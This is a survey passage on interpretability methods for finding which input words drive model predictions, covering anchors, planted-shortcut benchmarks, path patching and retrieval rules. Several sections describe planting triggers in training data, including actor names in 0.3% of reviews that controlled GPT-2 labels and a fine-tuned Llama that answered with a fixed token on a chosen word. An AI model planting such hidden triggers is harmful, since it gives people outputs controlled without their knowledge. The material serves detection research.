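Changing the input tests a trained model. To find out whether the word's effect comes from the training data, an experimenter has to change the data, for example by adding or editing examples until the word occurs equally often with each label, then train a new model and repeat the insertion test. If the word no longer has an effect, the original effect came from the word occurring more often with one label.

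Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, reversed this experiment by creating a link between actors' names and review labels. They cut IMDB film reviews down to two sentences around an actor's name and trained GPT-2 to classify them. In 0.3% of the training set (72 reviews), they replaced the name with that of a "Good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "Bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews in three versions. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over four training runs.

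| True label | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Putting the wrong actor in a review cut accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Accuracy still fell by four points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label. A word can therefore strongly affect predictions for the texts that contain it, even if it is too rare to affect many ordinary predictions.

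Retraining can mislead because it produces a different model. The new model starts from different random parameters, and editing the training data may have removed useful examples or created new artifacts. A fair comparison needs several training runs and a control model trained on data with the same number of edits to unrelated words.

A model that has stopped using an artifact may score worse on a test set that contains the same artifact, because using it led to correct answers there. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) therefore tests models on other datasets, and proposes a training method that reduces reliance on artifacts without extra data.

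### Confident predictions on meaningless fragments

Anyone who tests a model by deleting one word at a time assumes that its confidence falls when a text loses its meaning. Feng and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails. Their procedure, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the least important word and stops just before the prediction would change. They estimated importance from gradients and used a beam search to find the shortest text that kept the prediction.

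One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the correct answer, his Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise described a man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model still predicted contradiction when only "dancing" remained, although its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. On average, input reduction shortened SNLI hypotheses to 1.5 words and SQuAD questions to 2.3.

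For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and asked crowdworkers to answer either the original or the reduced version. The model gave the same answer to both versions. The table gives the crowdworkers' accuracy (F1 for SQuAD), including on fragments from models that Feng and colleagues later repaired. VQA is a dataset of questions about pictures.

| Task | Original | Reduced | Reduced, repaired model |
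|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

These fragments show that sufficiency tests that delete words can mislead. The model still predicted contradiction when only "dancing" was left, but that is a poor reason to conclude that it labelled the full hypothesis a contradiction because of "dancing". The model may be overconfident about fragments. Testing other single words from the hypothesis, such as "street", would show whether "dancing" has any special effect.

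Deleting a word can also change which other words matter. In another SQuAD question, about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. Removing a single unimportant word made it the least important. A leave-one-out score therefore describes a word's effect in one exact sentence and may not hold for a slightly shorter one.

Feng and colleagues blame the way models learn. Ordinary training rewards confidence in the right label and includes no nonsense on which the model should be unsure. Their repair was to continue training on both normal examples and reduced ones, maximising

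Σ ln p(y | x) + λ Σ H(x̃)

The first sum covers normal examples. In the second, x̃ is a reduced example and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model assigns all labels equal probability. The weight λ balances the two sums. After this training, accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, but the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length didn't produce this improvement, so extra training on short texts can't explain it.

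The data may still be part of the cause. When the researchers gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to the Decomposable Attention model, it made the same prediction as the original network on 81.3% of them. The two networks, which differ in design, may agree this often because both learned the same artifacts from SNLI.

### Tests with a planted answer

Explanation methods are meant to identify the important word without a separate experiment for each candidate, but they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). To find out which methods are reliable, researchers plant a word that determines the label and check whether each method identifies it.

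Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, started with two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. They added 20% more examples, each a copy of an existing text with invented tokens inserted and a label that depended only on those tokens. They used three kinds of rule:

- one word: a single token gives the label;
- word in context: that token counts only if a second token is also present;
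- ordered pair: the same two tokens give one label in one order and the other label in the reverse order.

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets where every text contained the planted tokens, models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. On the ordinary test sets, training on the altered data lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so normal testing would not have revealed the shortcut.

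The table shows how well four methods found the planted tokens in SST reviews. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens that a method ranked highest. Gradient size measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's vector, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one. Each cell gives the precision for BERT, then for an LSTM.

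| Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient times input found the single word every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. Settings also mattered. On BERT, LIME's precision for ordered pairs in long IMDB reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.71 with 3,000. The results come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

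Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs, then compared each explanation method's highlights with those expected from a model that used only the planted feature. They scored the comparison on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Gradient highlights for the tag in hand X-rays scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the highlights matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. In text, a highlighted word may also be one that stands out but that the model doesn't rely on.

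The researchers also asked 200 people to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. People who had not been warned about planted marks did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the three types of explanation. Of those who had been warned, only users of a method that tests concepts chosen in advance did so, giving a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

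In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a newer language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it to respond with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a chosen word, and to answer other prompts normally. They made two versions. The second responded to the word more reliably but lost more ability on other tasks. The table shows the share of each method's score that was assigned to the chosen word, where 1 is best. The two Shapley methods divide credit among tokens by testing them in many combinations.

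| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Deletion succeeded perfectly on the second version, but the design favours it. The fixed response depends on the word, and nothing else in the prompt can trigger that response, so removing the word must change the output. The low scores on the first version are harder to interpret, because if that model's output did not always depend on the word, a method that assigned the word little importance may have been right.

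Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether explanation methods could distinguish a planted actor's name from a random one. LIME did this better than integrated gradients and about as well as a new method based on the model's internal activity.

None of these four groups tested anchors, so we don't know how often an anchor search would find a planted word. The one-word rule should be easy to find, because keeping that word fixes the label whatever happens to the rest. The ordered pair would probably cause trouble, because an anchor records only which words are present, not their order, and the usual replacement schemes leave those words in their original positions. An anchor containing the two tokens could therefore have a precision near 1 on the copies but predict the wrong label for every text with the tokens in the other order.

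### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Planted words provide a known answer, but they are artificial. Balkır and colleagues studied words that classifiers had learned to use from real data, and checked the words' scores against the classifiers' errors on separate sentences. They used two BERT classifiers trained on each of three datasets, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse of any kind.

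They measured necessity and sufficiency with the same tools. To test whether "women" was necessary in "I hate women", they masked groups of words that included "women", had a language model fill the gaps with neutral text, and recorded how often the label changed. To test sufficiency, they kept "women" and rewrote the words around it. They made about 100 altered copies for each word, and gave more weight to copies with fewer altered words when calculating necessity.

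The table compares the sufficiency of each word in plainly hateful sentences with the share of neutral or friendly sentences about the same group that the classifier flagged.

| Classifier | "women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
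| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

High sufficiency coincided with many false alarms in both groups. This supports a claim about a word more strongly than any score alone, because a measurement on hateful sentences correctly predicted what would happen on harmless ones.

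Necessity was a less reliable predictor. Balkır and colleagues expected a classifier with low necessity for identity terms to flag abuse aimed at other targets, such as artists or cauliflower. As expected, the Founta abuse model, which had the lowest necessity, flagged 37% of abusive remarks about objects, while the Vidgen hate model, which had the highest, flagged none. But the Founta hate and Vidgen abuse models both had a necessity of 0.82 for "women", and they flagged 15% and 61% of abusive remarks about individuals, respectively. The results probably depended as much on what each classifier had learned to detect as on its reliance on the identity term.

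The researchers compared their scores with LIME and SHAP, but not with anchors. SHAP, which also divides credit for a prediction among the words, gave "Muslims" almost the same average score in two of the abuse models, 0.39 for Founta and 0.37 for Davidson. Yet the Founta model flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, compared with 22% for the Davidson model. SHAP's single score did not show that the word was mainly sufficient for a flag in the Founta model and mainly necessary in the Davidson model.

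### From behaviour to computation

All of these tests involve changing a text or the training data and observing the output. They can show a pattern, such as "replacing this actor's name changes the label in 30% of reviews". Like the three tests on the Okafor review, though, they don't show how the model computes its answer. The name might affect the label directly, or it might change how the model interprets the words around it, so that "I dozed off" has more or less influence on the label.

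Bastings and colleagues accept this limit for explanations that score input words. They say these explanations don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between words. Telling the two possibilities apart requires measurements inside the network.

Eshuijs and colleagues made such measurements on GPT-2. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. To find the parts that carried the effect of the "Bad" actor's name, they used a method called path patching:

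1. Run the model on a positive review with the "Bad" actor.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and store the output of every component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.
4. Measure the change in the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative".

A few attention heads in late layers had the largest direct effect, particularly one in the last layer. They paid more attention to the planted name than to random names, and used information that MLPs, especially the first, had added to the name's tokens. The researchers conclude that the model bases part of its decision on the name alone. This supports the explanation that the name affects the label directly, which swapping names could not have established.

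To test whether this pathway was sufficient, they gave the model a random name but inserted the pathway's activity from the "Bad" name. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. To test whether the heads were necessary, they switched them off. The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point.

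The pathway therefore explains most of the effect, but a substantial part comes through other pathways. Switching off a head can also make its role look smaller than it is, because later heads may compensate, just as a second word of praise can hide the effect of deleting the first. The evidence also comes from only one type of shortcut in one small model.

Internal measurements need checking against known answers too. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* scores a language model's internal features (patterns of activity) and compares the scores with the effects of altering those features. A correlation near zero could mean that the scores are wrong or that the experiment is too insensitive to confirm good ones. To tell which, the paper returns to pairs of sentences that differ by one sentiment word. Deleting a positive word should lower the model's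 preference for the positive label, so an experiment that doesn't detect this drop can't be trusted to judge the features.

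## Applying the tests to models that generate text

A sentiment classifier outputs one of two labels, so a program can easily check whether a varied copy of the input gets the same label as the original. A large language model might word the same answer differently, answering "When did the factory open?" with "1987" for one copy of a prompt and "It opened in 1987" for the next. Before measuring an anchor's precision on such a model, an experimenter has to decide which outputs count as the same answer, which parts of the prompt to vary, and how to handle answers that change by chance.

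### What counts as the same answer

Exact matching compares the two strings, which takes little compute and gives repeatable results. But it counts a rewording such as "It opened in 1987" as a changed answer, which makes the measured precision too low. An experimenter can avoid this by asking the model to choose from a fixed list of options, which turns it back into a classifier. All the earlier definitions then apply, but only to the model's choices from that list, which may differ from what it would write freely.

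For free text, a person or another model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured precision. If a judge wrongly accepts half of the changed answers as equivalent, a rule with a true precision of 0.90 appears to reach 0.95. Researchers have found that some model graders accept even answers with no content.

An experimenter can test each output for a property, such as recommending a particular drug, instead of comparing answers. In a trigger search, that property replaces the target label. A gradient search needs a smooth substitute for the property, such as the probability of a chosen target text.

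### Answers that change by chance

Language models usually draw each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "1987" on 90% of runs, whichever copy of the prompt it receives. Every rule then has a measured precision of 0.90, including the rule that fixes the entire prompt, so the search can't find an anchor at a threshold of 0.95. If the reference answer is itself a single random draw, and the other 10% of runs all give "1978", the expected agreement is only

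0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but users may run the model at a different setting. Taking a majority vote over five answers per copy raises the chance of getting "1987" from 0.90 to 0.991, but requires five times as many runs. In either case, running the unchanged prompt many times first is useful. If its answers agree less often than the threshold requires, a failed search is not evidence that the word doesn't matter.

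### The cost of a long prompt

An anchor search tries every condition not yet in the rule, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has 2,000 one-token candidates, so taking ten samples of each requires 20,000 model calls in the first round. At one second per call, with no calls in parallel, that takes about five and a half hours. A greedy search that also took ten samples per candidate in the second round would need another 19,990 calls.

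Ten samples are also too few to confirm an anchor. If the model gives the same answer on all ten copies, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the precision is above 0.74. Confirming a precision above 0.95 with the same confidence takes at least 59 copies. Even an adaptive search has to try each candidate at least once.

Varying larger units takes far fewer model calls. If the same prompt consists of 100 sentences, sampling each one-sentence rule ten times takes 1,000 calls. If it consists of ten documents, sampling each one-document rule ten times takes 100 calls, and testing every combination of documents once takes 1,024. This only identifies which document matters, so to find the word, the experimenter can then vary the sentences in that document, and finally the words in the sentence that matters.

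The experimenter also has to keep the question and the instructions fixed. Otherwise, random replacement would damage them, and the model would answer a different question on each copy.

### Rules for retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, explain the output of such systems with rules about which documents are present. The user supplies a test O that returns 1 if an answer has some property, such as being correct, and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be any selection of the retrieved documents, including none or all of them, and M(T) the model's answer when the prompt contains only that selection. For a set of documents A, the rules are:

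- retention rule: O(M(T)) = 1 for every T that contains all of A;
- omission rule: O(M(T)) = 1 for every T that contains none of A.

A retention rule expresses sufficiency with a precision of exactly 1, like an abductive explanation, but only for selections from the retrieved documents. An omission rule can express a strict form of necessity. If O tests whether the answer is wrong, the rule means that the model answers incorrectly without A, whatever other documents it has.

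A retention rule for A holds only if every larger selection that contains A passes the test. The program therefore starts with all the documents and works down to smaller selections. When a selection fails, no smaller selection within it can be a rule, so the program skips them. Suppose there are four documents and the model answers correctly whenever it has document 4. The full set passes, and of the four sets of three, only the one without document 4 fails. This rules out the seven smaller selections without document 4. The program makes nine calls instead of 16 and finds that document 4 is sufficient on its own.

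Rorseth and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two documents and come with distractors, documents that are supposed to be irrelevant. For 50 questions, they gave GPT-5 Mini up to ten documents and searched for sets of these documents that always led to a correct answer when retained, or to a wrong one when omitted. A program first compared each answer with the correct one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and accents. If they differed, GPT-5 Mini judged whether they were equivalent. An expert reviewed 100 of its judgements and found that 98.89% of the answers it accepted were correct and that it rejected no correct ones.

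With ten documents, the search used about 500 calls for retention rules and 250 for omission rules, compared with 1,024 for testing every selection. A combined search for both used about 750, which saved almost nothing over separate searches, though it did save calls with fewer documents. Each extra document doubles the number of selections, so the search becomes impractical for many more than ten. Rorseth and colleagues suggest merging documents or searching them in batches.

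In a simulation with a model that answered correctly only when it had both necessary documents, the search skipped about 75% of selections for retention rules and 25% for omission rules. Retention rules should therefore have taken less work to find. They took more work with GPT-5 Mini because it often answered correctly without both documents, so more retention rules held and the program had more selections to check.

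This behaviour can produce misleading rules. If the model can answer a question from its training alone, any document will seem sufficient to produce that answer. When no documents are present, Rorseth and colleagues' program records "N/A" as the answer instead of querying the model. The empty rule therefore never passes, and the search would return a separate retention rule for every document, however irrelevant. Asking the model the question without documents would reveal the problem, just as measuring the empty rule does for an anchor.

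A further experiment used five documents per question and three models: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. From the dataset's labels, the researchers expected 24 omission rules and eight retention rules per question, with one retention rule for each selection of documents that includes both necessary ones. The search found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones. Almost all the omission rules it found were expected, but it missed many of the expected ones.

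Some of the unexpected rules accurately described the model. One question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. Several supposed distractors included release dates for early Beastie Boys songs, so any one of them, combined with the document about The Shins, was enough to answer it. The experiment counted such a rule as an error because it didn't match the dataset's labels.

A rule that allows no exceptions can also fail by chance. With ten documents, a retention rule for two of them must hold on 256 selections. If the model answers each one correctly 99% of the time, the probability that all 256 pass is 8%. In the experiment with five documents, the researchers set the temperature to 1.0 and took majority votes over one to ten answers, and the number of answers made almost no difference. But with five documents, a two-document rule has to hold on only eight selections, and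 the answers were short facts, so chance could matter much more with ten documents or longer answers.

### Rules tied to neurons

Retention and omission rules describe only inputs and outputs. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, link rules to individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP adds to the network's internal representation of a token. Their method, MechaRule, requires white-box access. They applied it to arithmetic problems such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers up to 299, as follows:

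1. A language model proposes properties of the problems, such as "first operand divisible by 3". A program combines these into rules that separate the problems the tested model solves from those it gets wrong.
2. Using these rules, the program selects problems to compare and neurons likely to matter.
3. It replaces the values of a whole group of neurons with their averages while the model writes its answer. If this could plausibly change the outcome on at least 20% of the problems on either side of the rule, the program splits the group in half and tests each part. Otherwise, it discards the group.
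4. For each single neuron that remains, it learns a rule that predicts on which problems replacing that neuron changes the outcome.

In the table, a neuron's rule is accurate if its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the real changes on problems not used to learn the rule. The last column gives the share of the model's wrong answers that became right for at least one neuron when the program replaced the neurons one at a time.

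| Model | Problems solved | Neurons found | With an accurate rule | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

For every problem that a model had solved, replacing at least one of these neurons made the answer wrong. For GPT-J, this result covers only 2% of the dataset, because the model solved so few problems.

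Testing neurons in groups saves a lot of work but can miss influential ones. On problems that Qwen2-7B had solved, the group search made less than 2% as many replacements as an exhaustive test and found 120 of the 160 influential neurons that test identified, including the 48 strongest. On problems the model had got wrong, the search found only 11 of 168.

A retention rule might be "if document 4 is in the prompt, the answer is correct". A neuron rule might be "if the first number is divisible by 3, replacing this neuron changes the outcome". The neuron rule links a property of the input to part of the computation, but it doesn't show that divisibility by 3 determined the answer. Sovrano and colleagues say their evidence shows that a neuron is necessary under this replacement, not that it is sufficient.

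The method could help test a claim about a single word if one of the proposed properties were "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'". A neuron that mattered mainly for hypotheses with that property would be a good place to look for the word's effect.

### Cues planted during fine-tuning

Modern language models learn from far more varied text than SNLI, but companies then train them further on narrower sets of example answers, which can also contain artifacts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted artifacts in the data for this further training, using three Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce good answers, and with DPO and KTO, which also use examples of bad ones.

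The researchers planted each pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on ordinary test questions, first with 10% and then with 90%.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: every result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
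| Documents: good answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Planted words hardly affected accuracy, while two of the other patterns caused large drops under SFT. But the small effect is weak evidence that the models ignored the words. Most correct solutions to a maths problem probably contain "the" or "in" anyway, so requiring them changes little. A model could also learn to add a keyword to every answer without getting more answers wrong.

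The study also reports no results for models trained on clean data. A cue in 10% of examples may already have had its full effect, since actors' names planted in 1% of training reviews were enough to control a GPT-2 classifier's labels. The planted words were in the answers rather than the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether a word in a prompt determines the output, which is what an anchor or trigger would show.

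### Sentence form as a cue

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a sentence's form as a cue, rather than a single word. They define form as the sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of fact, giving each type of fact its own form. Statements about countries, for example, followed the pattern "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", and the model had to supply the last word.

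The researchers then tested the models on the usual form for each type of fact and on forms borrowed from other types. They also changed the wording. Each cell gives the share of correct answers with the usual form, then with a borrowed one.

| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
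| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase in a different form | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Borrowed sentence forms cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points when the wording matched that used in training. When sentences kept their usual form, replacing words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy, even though it changed the meaning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that sentence form can override meaning.

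The results with random words suggest that sentence form alone isn't enough. Those prompts kept the usual sequence of parts of speech, yet at most 24% of the answers were correct. Synonyms and antonyms are related to the original words, so the models may have relied on both form and vocabulary. The deliberately vague wording is another problem. "Has an association with" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country, so the sentence form was one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply.

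Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. The tasks were sentiment analysis of tweets (Sentiment140) and a version of SNLI (e-SNLI). The table compares accuracy on synonym versions of the "in-domain" and "cross-domain" templates.

| Model | Sentiment140 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% / 48% | 61% / 46% |
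| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% / 33% | 84% / 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 44% | 53% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 44% / 21% |

Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates each model had learned with each task, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording. Part of the gap therefore comes from how they sorted the templates. If a model fails with a template because its wording is confusing, it will probably fail with a near-synonym of that template too, whatever it learned about sentence forms. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2.

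The planted keywords are the only single-word cues in these two studies. A date is a class of expressions, and an answer's position, its numerical range and the form of a sentence are not words. An anchor search can easily miss a cue that is not a word, because the part-of-speech scheme gives every copy the same sentence form. If that form kept the answer the same, the search could wrongly attribute the effect to a word. Comparing the result with paraphrases, or other copies that change the form, would reveal the mistake.

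### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they give an answer. An anchor can be a valid rule about the final answer even if the model reaches that answer by different reasoning on different copies. The anchor therefore doesn't show whether the word played a part in the reasoning. Reading the reasoning doesn't settle this either. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it displays.

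*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measures how one prompt word affects both a model's reasoning and its answer. The experiment used Qwen-3.5-4B and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Where the researchers found a word they classed as inert, they set the model's stored internal values for it to zero and ran the model again. The reasoning changed in substance on 29.4% of these problems and the final answer on 23.0%. The answer went from wrong to right on 13.5% and from right to wrong on 4.6%. On at least 6.4% of the problems, the reasoning changed but the answer didn't, so a test that checked only answers would have missed the word's effect. These rates cover only problems where the researchers had found a word to suppress, so they don't apply to words in general.

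An experimenter who can supply the start of a model's reply can test whether a word affects the answer through the written reasoning. They collect one chain of reasoning from the prompt with the word and another from the prompt without it, then swap the chains and let the model finish. If the answer matches the one the chain originally led to, the word's effect passed through the written text. If it matches the prompt's original answer, the word affected the answer in some other way. The test is imperfect because a model may treat reasoning that doesn't match its prompt differently from reasoning it wrote for that prompt.

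The deciding token may also be in the reply, where an anchor search that varies only the prompt would miss it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that seemingly uninformative opening tokens can lead Olmo-3-7B to reason through a problem. The researchers edited part of the training data and retrained the model to see whether this changed which openings worked. In one example, they began the reply to a factorisation problem with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Chicken". A model trained on the unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets, while one trained on the edited data solved the original problem.

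### Which models researchers have tested

The experiments with anchors on text used classifiers no newer than the BERT family. Rorseth and colleagues tested small commercial models from 2025, but limited replies to 100 tokens and set reasoning effort to the minimum, so their results apply mainly to short, direct answers. Sovrano and colleagues used GPT-J, from 2021, and two Qwen2 models from 2024. The work on surface cues covers Llama 3.1 and 3.2, OLMo-2, Llama 4 and GPT-4o, but Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models. The two 2026 experiments on reasoning used open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

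None of these experiments included a flagship commercial model from 2026. Triggers also transfer inconsistently among large language models, so an experimenter who finds an influential word in a small open model has to repeat the test on the system they want to make a claim about.
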